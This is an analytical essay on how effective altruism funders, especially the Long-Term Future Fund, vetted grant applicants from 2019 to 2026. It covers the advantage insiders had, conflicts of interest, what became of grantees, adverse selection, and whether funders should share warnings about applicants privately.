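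The table can't show which bar is right, because that depends on the projects that clear a lower bar but not a higher one, and above all on what happens when they go wrong. If the worst outcome is a wasted grant, a fund with idle money loses little by supporting them. But if a project has a 5% chance of doing 19 times as much harm as the good it would otherwise do, its expected value is zero.

The commenter who raised the point thought that funders worried too much about EA's reputation and that this made it harder to innovate. Kulveit was more worried about rare disasters. He argued that a commercial start-up can't do much worse than fail, whereas a project on extinction risk or public outreach might achieve its goals and still do great harm that few people would foresee. That is a stronger reason to vet such projects carefully than to set a high bar for everything else, such as paying someone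 to study for three months. Nobody in the discussion gave figures on how often small EA projects had done harm, so each side relied on its own sense of the danger.

Unspent money is not necessarily lost, either. *The EA movement has a lot of money* compares a funder's bar to the hurdle rate that a company sets for its investments. If the bar is too low, the funder wastes money. If it is too high, the money sits idle, but the funder can save it for better projects later. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) lists building grantmaking capacity among the good reasons to delay spending. This reply depends on funders then building that capacity, and Hazell could still count no more than 60 AI safety grantmakers in 2026.

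### The unexplained "no"

Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021, when he thought it even more relevant. At a conference in London he had seen a surge of new initiatives, and even more money was going unspent. He had also applied to the EA Meta Fund with a project he called a bit wacky, and his team gave the application a 20% chance of success. The fund's reply amounted to "No". Because the team already expected a refusal, Alfrink calculated that the reply contained only about 0.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The team learned almost nothing from it about what to change.

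He suggested that this might explain why people close to grantmakers seemed to win grants so often. They can find out in conversation what a grantmaker wants, while everyone else has to guess. Kulveit had described a similar divide in 2019. People at the core of the EA network got comments on a draft by sharing it with a few relevant people, while those further out struggled to get honest feedback. Most rejections came with little explanation because of practical and legal constraints.

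As with Open Philanthropy's work tests, hiding applicants' names would not remove this advantage, but giving reasons to everyone would reduce it. For the fund in the table, ten minutes of written comments for each of 100 applicants would take about 17 hours, or 8% of its assessors' time. The fund could manage this, but it would add to its existing shortage of hours. Alfrink's claim that insiders often won was an impression, and he gave no success rates to support it.

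A conversation with a grantmaker changed his own project's plans for the year. In *Our plan for 2019-2020*, the RAISE team reported that the conversation had made them drop a long-held belief that they needed concrete outputs to win recognition. They moved from building a course towards research and consulting. Readers criticised the new plan heavily, and the team went back to revise it. It's far from clear that talking to the grantmaker improved the project.

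Explaining what funders want also has a drawback. A prominent grantmaker had told Alfrink that applicants to one earlier programme described their existing work as EA and carried on as before. Alfrink answered that ordinary employers have the same problem and mostly solve it by talking to their staff regularly.

### Remedies proposed at the time

Based on that comparison, Alfrink proposed in 2021 that funders train more grantmakers and let each of them make exploratory grants alone. The first grant should be generous but short, and funders should talk to the grantee at the end of every period and stop paying as soon as they lose confidence. A supporter in Berkeley had funded RAISE this way, with a monthly conversation of about an hour, and eventually stopped, which Alfrink said finally gave him the information he needed to close the project.

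The main attraction of this approach is that it replaces a guess about a stranger with evidence of the stranger's work. It saves time only if the first check is light. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Different levels of vetting based on grant size* compares two grants the organisation had received, and the $1.5 million grant involved only about 1.5 times as much vetting as the $150,000 one. At that rate, giving away $1.5 million in ten equal grants would take nearly seven times as much vetting as giving it in one. Short grants also suit people with savings better than people who would have to leave a job. A monthly conversation may come too late if the danger is a single harmful publication.

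Another suggestion was to let more people practise vetting through donor lotteries. If 100 donors each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, ten winners would have $100,000 each to give away, enough to fund a small new organisation for a year. The winners would learn to vet by giving away real money, and a large funder could later look at their record. One person replying to Zabel guessed that the bottleneck was managing, mentoring and vetting grantmakers, and the lotteries would help with that.

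Ben West's *Identifying Talent without Credentialing In EA*, published two days after Alfrink's post, offered ideas for hiring. Employers that recruit only from elite universities must compete with each other, and no degree certifies some of the things EA cares about, such as keeping dangerous information secret. West proposed hiring more untested people for work in which one great success outweighs many failures. He also proposed training people even though they might later leave. An ordinary company loses its investment when a trainee joins a competitor, but a donor who supports both organisations loses very little. Such training might have helped keep some of the applicants Muehlhauser feared losing.

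One employer replied that a reliable work test and interview already made it possible to hire without much regard to credentials. West asked why a small organisation should expect to hire better than nearly all companies, which strongly prefer people with a long record. Another commenter answered that managers often choose the candidate who is easiest to defend, and that hardly anyone had ten years' experience in EA research. Research skills are also easier to test, since a candidate can be asked to build a cost-effectiveness model, while no comparable task exists for an executive.

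Several people wanted funders to share applications, so that a founder could apply once and reach them all. The EA Angel Group, a network of individual donors, had received fewer referrals than it hoped for and tried to exchange proposals with EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The attempt stalled for about five months. One objection was that sharing would lead to adverse selection, because each funder would keep the good proposals and pass on the rest. One of the group's two organisers replied that this assumes the first funder can tell good proposals from bad, and that even successful venture capital firms regularly turn down companies later worth billions.

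The same organiser had built a prototype of a public platform for projects and received mostly positive feedback on it. One member of the community tried to block the launch, partly because they wanted a central organisation behind it instead of a newer team. The organisers disagreed but stopped work to avoid upsetting this person. The idea came up again later, and *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* lists another plan for a common application, dated May 2022, among earlier proposals.

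## The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grants

A month after Alfrink complained that EA funders backed established organisations, one of those funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), recommended 23 grants totalling $923,150, most of them to individuals, and published its managers' reasons. In some of these, the managers were unusually frank about how well they knew certain applicants and how little they knew about others.

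The fund accepted applications from anyone for about a month, received an unexpected donation of roughly $715,000, and reopened for another two weeks. It received nearly 100 applications. Five managers, all unpaid and most with other full-time jobs, scored them from −5 to +5 and discussed every application that at least one of them liked. Partway through, some managers worried that this process favoured grants that everyone found vaguely good but nobody was excited about. The fund then switched to letting each manager direct 15% of the budget largely on personal judgement, unless a colleague vetoed the choice. The new system added only one grant to the final list and removed one.

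The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed the fund, still had to approve the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout page shows that the fund paid 21 of the 23 grants, a total of $875,150. CEA declined $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), who wanted to work on preventing burnout in the community. The first version of her grant did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA judged a revised version to be outside the fund's historical scope. CEA had not yet decided on the other unpaid grant, $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction to mathematics olympiad contestants. Private donors paid for both. CEA's check stopped the fund from paying Lee, but a donor who already knew of her application could still fund her.

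### How acquaintance worked as evidence

Alex Zhu, one of the managers, recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan to study what particular AI systems can and cannot represent internally. The two had founded a software company together, and Srinivasan had been its chief technology officer. Zhu disclosed this, called the research promising, and added, "I personally learn a lot about AI safety every time I talk with him." The same sentence appears in Zhu's reasons for two other $30,000 grants. Zhu also said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the quality of all three grantees' work.

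Running a company with someone for years is a good way to learn whether they are capable, but it also gives a person reasons to want a friend to succeed. A reader can't separate the two. Donors had to trust Zhu's judgement of conversations that only he could use as direct evidence.

Oliver Habryka, who wrote most of the explanations, relied more often on other people's opinions. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects, though he thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. Habryka admired how Turner had entered the field, reviewing mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asking for criticism early. But he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without endorsements from alignment researchers whose judgement he trusted. Those endorsements outweighed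 his scepticism, but an applicant with the same ideas whom none of those researchers had noticed would probably have been turned down.

Two other grants rested on closer ties. Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 for independent research, lived in the same group house as Habryka, the main person behind the grant recommendation. Habryka acknowledged that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's competence. He relied on his own good impression of Flexman and a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, a researcher who wanted to work with Flexman.

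Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 to study AI forecasting after leaving the research group AI Impacts. Habryka had read a little of McCaslin's work and liked it, but said this was not why he recommended the grant. He argued that finding a new place for someone the community already trusts takes less effort than finding someone new. An equally skilled outsider, he wrote, would have to spend "a few years understanding the community and demonstrating that they can be trusted".

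That statement is candid about the insider's advantage, and it is partly an argument about efficiency. If trust takes years to build, a fund gets more from people who already have it. But whether an applicant needs those years depends on what the fund requires. Someone who wants $30,000 to write forecasting reports can show a sample of forecasting work in an afternoon, and the fund could judge the reports when they arrived. Several years in a community seem a lot to ask for a grant of that size.

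The fan fiction grant doesn't fit a simple charge of cronyism, because Habryka did not know the applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, and had received no major strong endorsement of him or his team. He called this the weakest part of the case for the grant. But the team was coordinating with two groups that had carried out similar projects, which reassured him, and he saw little that could go wrong. He also barely knew Anthony Aguirre, who received $70,000 for the forecasting website Metaculus.

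Yagudin's idea, however, was very familiar to the managers. The book, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, teaches scientific reasoning through its plot, and Habryka credited it with bringing many of the community's leading people into the field, including some of the fund's managers and some of that round's grantees. An unknown applicant could win money by proposing something the managers already loved, but one whose idea was also unfamiliar had two obstacles to overcome.

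### The price of judging a stranger

When a commenter asked why the fund had rejected promising projects, Habryka's first answer was that some plans seemed good but he had no time to assess the people behind them. He said this probably explained why the grants were skewed towards people the managers had dealt with before. This is the closest thing in the published record to an admission that the fund passed over able strangers, although Habryka could not say how many of them were able because he had not assessed them.

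Habryka objected to the idea that applicants needed to know a manager personally. He had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees whose write-ups he counted as his. It mattered a great deal, though, whether someone he trusted could vouch for an applicant, or whether the applicant had shown good judgement in public, for instance on LessWrong or the EA Forum. A referral from the economist Tyler Cowen helped one applicant, though Habryka had exchanged only one series of emails with him. The fund had also chosen managers whose networks did not overlap, and only Habryka lived full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area. These steps let more people get a hearing, but not those who have neither a public record on the right forums nor a referee the managers recognise.

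A commenter suspected that managers picked up their information at parties. Habryka replied that he hardly went to any and that his evidence came from solving problems with people at work. He trusted this more than interviews, in which an applicant tries to look good and the interviewer tries to see through it. The preference is reasonable, since working with someone resembles a long work test, but only people who are already insiders can take that test.

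Word of mouth can also hurt an applicant. Habryka said he was not excited about ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, partly because he had had bad experiences with some of its team and heard similar reports from others. He also doubted its main idea. ALLFED asked for details in private and wondered whether its neurodiverse staff's communication style had played a part. Applicants ordinarily never learn that such reports exist, and ALLFED could respond only because Habryka had published his feedback at its request.

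Habryka estimated that evaluating a stranger took at least five extra hours, and often ten, to conduct interviews, check references and look more closely at the plan. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. If an early screen removed half of the 100 applications, the rest would take 250 to 500 hours, which he equated to about two people working full time for the month of the review. One commenter replied that this did not seem unreasonable for giving away nearly $1 million.

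The money for this was available. Another commenter calculated that Habryka's estimate of CEA's costs valued staff time at about $85 an hour, so 500 hours would cost $42,500, or 4.6% of the round. Someone else proposed spending about 5% of the fund on staff. Habryka thought a part-time assistant might be worthwhile but did not know who would manage one. He thought finding more fund managers was harder, because nearly everyone with a record of good judgement in the field already had a full-time job. The fund was therefore short of trusted assessors, and it mostly identified them the same way it identified good applicants.

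At least one expert, a representative of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, offered to review some proposals for free. The institute, another applicant that did not get a grant, pointed out that Habryka had reviewed its policy work while admitting that policy was not his speciality. It suggested sending proposals to outside reviewers, as scientific funders do. The offer is some evidence that the fund had not run out of people able to judge applications, although peer review has its own biases and a rejected applicant is not a neutral adviser.

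Money limited the fund as well as time. Habryka told another organisation that if the fund had more money, the next grants would be no more than about 20% less valuable than the weakest ones it was making. Some applicants had therefore been assessed and looked nearly as good as those who were funded, but were rejected for lack of money. The shortage of vetting explains only the rejections of applicants whom nobody assessed.

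The fund's minimum grant of $10,000 was another obstacle. Habryka guessed that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 to process, so very small ones seemed wasteful. But a small grant is a cheap way to find out whether a stranger is any good. One commenter suggested counting the $2,000 as part of each grant's cost, since a $5,000 grant that did $50,000 worth of good would still be worth making.

### Complaints about the grants and the "vetting constrained" reply

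The post drew more than 180 comments. Some readers thought managers should stay out of decisions about their friends. Others saw the grant to Lee as a sinecure, and one said that organisations had a history of setting a lower bar for members of the Bay Area community. Habryka justified Lee's grant by saying that EA organisations paid too little for staff to build up savings, and that people who burned out working for them needed time to recover.

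The fan fiction attracted the most detailed criticism. One commenter argued that the books, at about $43 a set for some 650 contestants, cost more than introductions to effective altruism, and that there was no evidence they worked better. The commenter thought a newcomer who read the fund's reasoning would lose faith in the movement. Supporters replied that the aim was to teach young people to think well, not to recruit them, and that the olympiad organisers had read this book and were happy to hand it out. The organisers' interest is a good reason to choose this book over another, but it doesn't show that spending $28,000 on books was among the best uses of the money.

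A more favourable reader went through the whole list and counted 20 of the 23 grants as going to people and projects that larger funders and individual donors would presumably have missed. By the same reader's count, several commenters had unresolved concerns about four grants worth $138,000, or 15% of the money. These figures are some evidence that the fund extended the reach of EA money, even if mainly through people its managers could check.

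The best-known defence came from a commenter who wrote that EA was "vetting constrained" and "network constrained". The commenter conceded that the system was neither optimal nor fair, but said "progress won't go faster by complaining about it". The commenter argued that new full-time grantmakers would have to leave other work of similar importance, and that harsh comments would discourage people from becoming grantmakers, publishing their reasons and, most of all, answering comments on those reasons. Published reasons mattered because they were one way for outsiders to learn what insiders already knew.

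A shortage of time explains why a manager might decline a plausible plan from a stranger, but not why Habryka should lead the decision on a housemate's grant. Passing that application to another manager would have taken perhaps a few hours, and the other four managers did not live with Flexman. Even with little time, the fund could have treated friends and strangers alike when it had little evidence for a grant, either by refusing both or by making small trial grants to both. It chose instead to give some people it knew the benefit of the doubt.

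The claim about complaints is also doubtful. A prospective applicant replied that nobody improves without criticism, and that people who direct so much of EA's money need to hear all of it. Another commenter answered that a few well-explained objections would help more than many quick reactions. Habryka wanted readers to feel free to share even their first impressions, and later said he was quite happy with how the conversation had gone. Readers who had doubts or questions about the process made the proposals for paid staff and for following up on grants.

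The worry about deterring openness has some merit, though. The explanations in Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups* were already much shorter. The reasons given were restructuring, fundraising and other commitments, not hostile comments. Writing long explanations takes up the same scarce hours as vetting, and a fund under pressure is likely to cut the explanations first.

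### How strictly should the EA Hotel choose its guests?

The same discussion included an argument about the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which had chosen to vet lightly. The hotel housed people working on EA projects for up to two years at little or no cost to them. It had applied to the fund and did not receive a grant in this round, but Habryka said he would probably recommend one in the next.

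One commenter pointed out that a hotel offering free board is a kind of grantmaker. It might support people who do harm by accident, and such people could be overrepresented among applicants. The commenter wanted better vetting. Habryka was hesitant because he valued the hotel as a safety net that let people take risks, including criticising powerful people and institutions. He thought a high barrier to entry would weaken that safety net, because people might fear losing their place after a failed project or an unpopular opinion. A vetting process could avoid this only if it rarely rejected good people and everyone could see that, and he thought such a process would take too many resources to build.

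The other commenter replied that the hotel should set a much lower bar than the fund, and that it could simply announce that it welcomed criticism of high-status people. By the end of the exchange, this commenter had moved towards small changes instead of large ones.

Habryka expected unvetted grants to be harmful on average but resisted stricter vetting at the hotel. These views may be compatible, since the hotel spent only about $7,500 per guest per year, a quarter of what the fund gave to many individuals, and could observe guests after they arrived. Alfrink, its interim manager at the time, met guests to discuss their work, and a former guest noted that these meetings were a chance to steer people away from risky projects. Observing someone for a month is likely to reveal more than five hours of interviews and references, and it doesn't require them to know anybody beforehand.

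Despite the low barrier and articles about the hotel in *The Economist* and *The Times*, few people from outside the movement applied, which surprised the hotel's founder. A place described as for effective altruists may put off other people before any vetting begins.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

In the April round, managers were supposed to abstain from scoring applications where they had a conflict of interest. The rule evidently did not stop one manager from being the main advocate for a housemate. Later in 2019, after the next round, a reader asked how the fund handled such cases, and a manager described the procedure.

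Whoever noticed a possible conflict of interest recorded it in the shared spreadsheet of applications, and the other managers decided whether the conflicted manager should withdraw from the vote. So far they had always agreed with the conflicted manager's own view. Any manager could veto any grant. If a conflicted manager's vote had affected the outcome, the fund disclosed the conflict and sometimes published a second opinion. For example, the fund gave Stag Lynn $23,000 to spend a year improving technical skills. It disclosed that Zhu had a personal connection to Lynn, and another manager added an assessment.

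The procedure was better than silence, because donors could see some of the ties and discount the recommendation. But conflicts were judged by the manager's own colleagues, and the fact that they never disagreed may mean either that managers were scrupulous or that nobody liked to object. The fund had no firm definition of a conflict. CEA was drafting a stricter policy, mainly about managers who recommend grants to their own or closely related organisations. It would not have covered most of the personal ties that the fund already flagged, which are the more common problem in a community where people live, work and socialise together.

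Zhu left the fund in early 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020 grants* (2020) introduced two new managers, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, who both worked in AI safety or AI strategy research. The fund wanted more capacity to evaluate grants in those areas carefully, and each of them worked on one round as a trial before joining. The fund could therefore expand its vetting capacity within a year or so by recruiting people already in the field.

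### What became of the grantees

Habryka said in 2019 that he wanted to check on past grants but the fund lacked the time, so he expected to review them mainly when people reapplied. Two years later Sempere (2021), who was outside the fund, did a first check in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searching Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for the results of grants from the April round and the one before it. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in April 2019, suggested the project. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23.

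| Outcome by 2021 | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, found it a little disappointing, and noted that it might be right for a fund that takes risks. The rate in the table is somewhat higher. Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) at least met expectations, and they account for 41% of the money. The largest share of the money is in the last row, but a blank there does not mean the grant failed. Sempere followed up and found that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Searching two community forums also makes insiders' work easier to find than anyone else's.

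Sempere published only two of the individual assessments. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 before the grant to 107,000 for the nine videos he made in the following two years. Vyacheslav Matyuhin's $50,000 kept a community centre in Moscow open until it could support itself, and in 2021 it was running eight to 12 online events a week. The EA Meta Fund had already rejected that project, so under the theory of adverse selection it should have been a poor grant. Among the other grants, the biosecurity summit took place with about 100 people, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists another $65,000 for Aguirre's work on Metaculus.

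Sempere noticed that, across the grants, people with experience of what they proposed to do had done significantly better. This supports judging applicants by their track record, which funders can do without knowing them personally. Anyone could watch Miles's videos, for example, before deciding whether to pay for more. But relying on track records favours people who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show, a drawback that Alfrink's trial grants were meant to reduce.

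None of this can show whom the fund missed, because Sempere did not look at the about 75 applicants it turned away. Even comparing grantees the managers knew with grantees they did not know would leave out strangers whose plans looked good but whom nobody had time to assess.

Those are the people to follow up, and Sempere's method would have worked for them too. A brief search for each rejected applicant would show what they managed without the money, which is a rough lower limit on what they might have done with it. The fund had their names and good reason not to publish them without permission, but it could have run the search privately or asked someone else to. The comments contain one such case, that of Jeffrey Ladish, who had asked for five months' funding to study how civilisation might recover from a collapse. Habryka had more doubts about the topic than about Ladish, and did not recommend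 a grant. Ladish spent a couple of months on the question anyway, concluded that governments were better placed to act on it than individuals, and moved on to other risks. The refusal probably did little harm, but Ladish had met Habryka several times and had people to vouch for him.

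## The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 case for caution

Habryka's main reason for avoiding strangers in 2019 was the time it took to judge them. Four years later another manager of the same fund gave a reason that applies even to donors with time to spare. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, argued that a well-known project that still has no funding may be worse than it looks, because other funders may have turned it down for reasons they cannot make public. ("Longtermist" grants aim to improve the long-term future, and many of them go to AI safety.)

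Linch Zhang, a volunteer and occasional contractor for the fund, was writing for new grantmakers and for rich donors who had begun to choose grants themselves. Linch welcomed them because more funders would bring more viewpoints, make it safer to criticise any one funder, and give projects outside the existing networks a better chance. But Linch also warned that newcomers might fund projects that others had rejected for good reason.

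### Why an unfunded project may be worse than it looks

When a donor hears of a promising project through the usual EA channels, the established funders have probably heard of it too, and it has probably applied to at least one of them. If it still needs money, a funder has probably turned it down, perhaps for a reason that isn't in the application. The donor should therefore think less of the project than the application alone would justify. This doesn't hold for a project the donor learned of through a very private contact, since it is less likely to have applied to any existing fund.

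Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. A grant makes a difference only if nobody else would have funded the project, and in those cases everyone else has either overlooked it or decided against it.

In an invented example, 100 projects look equally good on paper, but only 40 are good. An established fund assesses them all and pays for 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of the 60 projects left unfunded, 12 are good, so a donor who picks one at random has a 20% chance of choosing a good project, compared with 40% in the original pool.

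Now suppose the fund has time to assess only 50 of the 100. This leaves 80 projects without money, including 26 good ones, so the donor's chance of picking a good one is about 33%. Adverse selection is therefore weaker when vetting is scarce. A fund that had no time to look at most strangers can't treat their lack of funding as strong evidence against them. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, made a similar point. Writing as abergal, she said many Open Philanthropy grantmakers were so short of capacity that she would not infer much about a project from the fact that Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

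A shortage of money weakens the inference in the same way. In *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), published three weeks before Linch's post, Caleb Parikh of EA Funds (posting as calebp) expected the Long-Term Future Fund to fall about $640,000 a month short of what it needed for projects it believed in. If the fund rejected one of those projects for lack of money, a donor who later came across it would have been wrong to take the rejection as a warning. The fund later published a fictionalised list of applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Nothing on the list suggests a hidden scandal, and the applicants include an international law expert who wanted $25,000 to finish a book on AI governance and a researcher with papers at major machine learning venues who wanted $60,000.

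Linch accepted much of this. Most rejected projects did not seem worth the money, and it was "quite risky" to assume that every unfunded project had a hidden flaw. But a new funder usually can't tell whether others never looked at a project or rejected it, or whether their reasons for rejecting it were good, bad, or irrelevant to the new funder.

### Why funders keep their reasons private

Publishing the reasons for each rejection would solve that problem, but Linch thought it often unwise and sometimes unethical. Writing up the reasons takes time, and some depend on private information. A funder that criticises a little-known applicant in public may look like a bully. Other funders might copy a published opinion until one manager's subjective judgement became the accepted view. Some promising applicants might also stay away for fear of public criticism.

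These are good reasons not to criticise rejected applicants in public, but most of them don't explain why a fund wouldn't tell applicants privately why it rejected them. A commenter asked whether applicants at least received a paragraph of feedback, and in most such cases they did not. Linch had once written fairly detailed comments for an applicant, was talked out of sending them, and later thought that not sending them was probably right. Linch would have liked to give more feedback if there were about three times as many grantmakers, but considered eight other tasks more important, including faster decisions and feedback for the most promising applicants. An applicant with friends among the grantmakers may learn the reasons for a rejection anyway, as Alfrink had suspected in 2021.

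### What the anonymised rejections show

Linch described nine examples, most from personal experience at the fund, with some details changed and some cases merged. Linch chose them partly because they involved possible harm or were otherwise interesting, so they are not a representative sample of rejections.

In one anonymised case, an academic sought funding for what the application called a new line of research into existential safety. None of the fund's managers knew the subject. Linch asked around, and a respected scientist in an adjacent field said the idea was a common line of inquiry in the applicant's subfield. This supports putting effort into vetting, because a generalist would have had no reason to doubt the application. Routine work can still be useful, so the main problem was the claim that it was new. Linch later classed this as an issue of character, not competence. That seems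 harsh if the academic was only overselling the idea, but Linch may have had evidence that the anonymised version leaves out.

Another applicant wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from the perspective of an academic discipline with very few people in the field. Linch found an acquaintance who worked in that general area and whom colleagues could vouch for. The acquaintance did not know the applicant's specialty, but said that the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the standard measures of the wider field.

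A defender can point out that the fund took an unfamiliar idea seriously enough to seek outside advice, and learned something its managers could not have judged alone. Some standards apply across a whole discipline, so a sociologist can spot a badly drawn sample even in a branch of sociology they have never studied.

A critic could use the same facts against the fund. It chose its adviser much as it had chosen many of its grantees in 2019, through acquaintance and a colleague's recommendation. The adviser was not a specialist, and the measures normally used in a large field may undervalue work in a small or new one. The applicant probably never heard the criticism and so could not answer it. More generally, the fewer people a discipline has in AI safety, the fewer of them the fund is likely to know, so applicants with the least familiar ideas tend to get the least qualified judges. Emailing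 one or two specialists from the literature the applicant cited might have settled the matter with a few hours' work.

Knowing people did not guarantee success either. Linch and colleagues rejected one application that had endorsements from community members and a lot of buzzwords, because they could not see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Two other applicants had already received grants from the fund. One had produced no results and did not explain why, and the other had produced mediocre results. Linch thought mediocre results might be the most common reason for rejection on the list. That is a sensible reason to reject an application, but it doesn't show how well the fund judges strangers.

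The best case for caution involves misconduct. Another manager had flagged rumours about an applicant whose proposal sounded promising. Linch investigated independently and found enough to decide against a grant. Linch said such an inquiry might find, for example, credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues or broken contracts. An applicant is unlikely to volunteer any of these, so a donor who only reads applications would probably miss them.

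In one case the fund's caution was a mistake. Linch noticed minor warning signs in an applicant's history and wanted to look into them, but soon learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. He called the case a good example of how too much caution can do more harm than good.

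The mistake came to light only because the other funder hadn't asked the Long-Term Future Fund first. If it had heard about the warning signs, it might have refused too, and nobody would have found out that the worries were unfounded. One case doesn't show how often this happens. But a funder can estimate how often it wrongly turns down good applicants by following up on those it doubted but others funded, and Linch wrote that other grantmakers or private donors had later funded many of the projects in the examples.

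### The charge about "value-aligned" advisers

The question of whom the fund consulted also came up in the comments on the EA Funds announcement that August. A long-time donor had described the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for EA infrastructure as a "slush fund" for friends, then conceded that this impression might be outdated or unfair. When someone shared the Long-Term Future Fund's latest report on its grants, the donor appreciated its openness but wrote that EA organisations tended to get their knowledge from "value-aligned" people who called themselves effective altruists, even when these were not the leading experts. The donor added that this could lead the organisations to fund friends and friends of friends.

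The donor, who had some experience with the spread of airborne disease, was talking about pandemics and had said they lacked the knowledge to judge the AI grants. They had seen a few examples of the problem but did not know how common it was. Someone replying on the fund's behalf called the complaint very generic and asked for specific cases, either grants the fund should not have made or, with the applicants' permission, rejected applications it should have funded. The donor offered to talk privately but did not want to dispute particular grants in public.

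The request was fair, since nobody can check an accusation without examples. But examples of bad grants are much easier to give than examples of good applications that the fund rejected. The fund publishes most of its grants and keeps its rejections private, so a critic has to find rejected applicants and persuade them to come forward, and some may be reluctant. Under the same announcement, JJ Hepburn wrote that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to close his organisation, AI Safety Support, and that he "might find the courage" to say more. Parikh apologised for the bad experience and invited him to get in touch.

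Linch's examples only partly answer the donor. In two of them the fund looked for expertise its managers lacked, but in at least one it wanted an adviser its own people could vouch for. Personal vouching makes it easier to trust the adviser's honesty, but it limits the choice to experts who know someone in the community.

### Private warnings between funders

Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs his own grants programme, suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask one another about an applicant. Linch replied that the fund was working on something similar with several other EA funders. Parikh added that the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had shared this kind of information for about a year, though data protection made this hard for most applications.

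A commenter called Yellow objected that Linch's reasons against publishing also count against private warnings, some of them more strongly. An opinion that is too subjective to publish is no more reliable when funders share it privately, and applicants can't correct claims they never hear. Yellow thought most of Linch's examples warranted either a public statement, as with plagiarism, or leaving each funder to make up its own mind. Another commenter was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling each other things they would not tell the applicant.

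Linch answered with rules for what one funder should tell another.

| Pass on | Keep back |
|---|---|
| That the applicant had an earlier grant, unless the funder promised secrecy | That the proposal fell below the funder's own bar |
| A judgement of earlier work that the other funder cannot see | A judgement of public work that the other funder can assess |
| What an inquiry into the applicant's character found, if the sources agree, or otherwise only the funder's conclusion | Anything the funder learned in confidence, such as that a family tragedy kept the applicant from completing a project |
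| An outside expert's opinion on a subject the other funder does not know | |

The rules would stop a good deal of gossip, such as a funder passing on a bare "we said no". But the rules allow the two kinds of warning that are hardest to check, which are conclusions about someone's character and expert judgements. A funder that hears only a conclusion about character doesn't know what evidence supports it. The acquaintance's opinion of the applicant from the under-represented discipline is an expert judgement of the kind Linch would share. Another commenter, Tiresias, would have withheld such opinions so that each funder had to find its own experts. Linch doubted that other funders had the time or the skill to do so.

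Linch also acknowledged that funders who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same mistakes. If five other funders heard the acquaintance's opinion and also refused, a later donor would see six refusals that all rested on one person's view. The refusals would make adverse selection seem like strong evidence against the applicant when it was weak. The funders were already not fully independent. Parikh reported that some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary.

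Still, never consulting anyone has drawbacks. Several donors told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would have done so, only more slowly. In several cases the fund had already rejected the project, and a message to the fund would have corrected the donor's mistake.

Later arrangements give applicants somewhat more control. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, it passed applications to other funders only with the applicants' agreement and told applicants where their applications had gone, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Most went to Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started. Funders there can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations, though evaluators can still restrict who sees a sensitive assessment. No funder can block another's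 grant.

A more public alternative is grantmaking.ai, a database of projects seeking money. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) promised to publish every application, review and decision in its first grant round, but admitted that public criticism could hurt people. Reviewers can still make the same mistakes when the process is public. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* worried that the first few comments or familiar names would sway reviewers. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but had decided against it for that round.

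### When a filter does more harm than good

Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, doubted that his organisation should put much effort into avoiding adverse selection. Manifund gives budgets to selected individuals, called regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. It had checked with other funders on only two of its first 20 or so grants. Chen thought funding longtermist projects was more like investing in very young companies, where one enormous success makes up for 99 failures, than like choosing a class at Harvard, where every weak student lowers the standard.

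Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that a grant can do harm beyond the money lost, unlike an investment in a start-up. Kulveit had made the same objection in 2019. A grantmaker might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or fund a person who publishes dangerous information without consulting anyone.

Chen agreed that this was a real concern but thought its weight depended on how large and common the harms were. He invented two sets of 100 projects, in which 95 achieve roughly nothing. The table adds a filter that removes every harmful project but also half the good ones.

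| The five projects that matter | Total if all 100 get money | Average total after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One at +1000, four at −100 | +600 | +500 |
| Two at +1000, three at −1000 | −1000 | +1000 |

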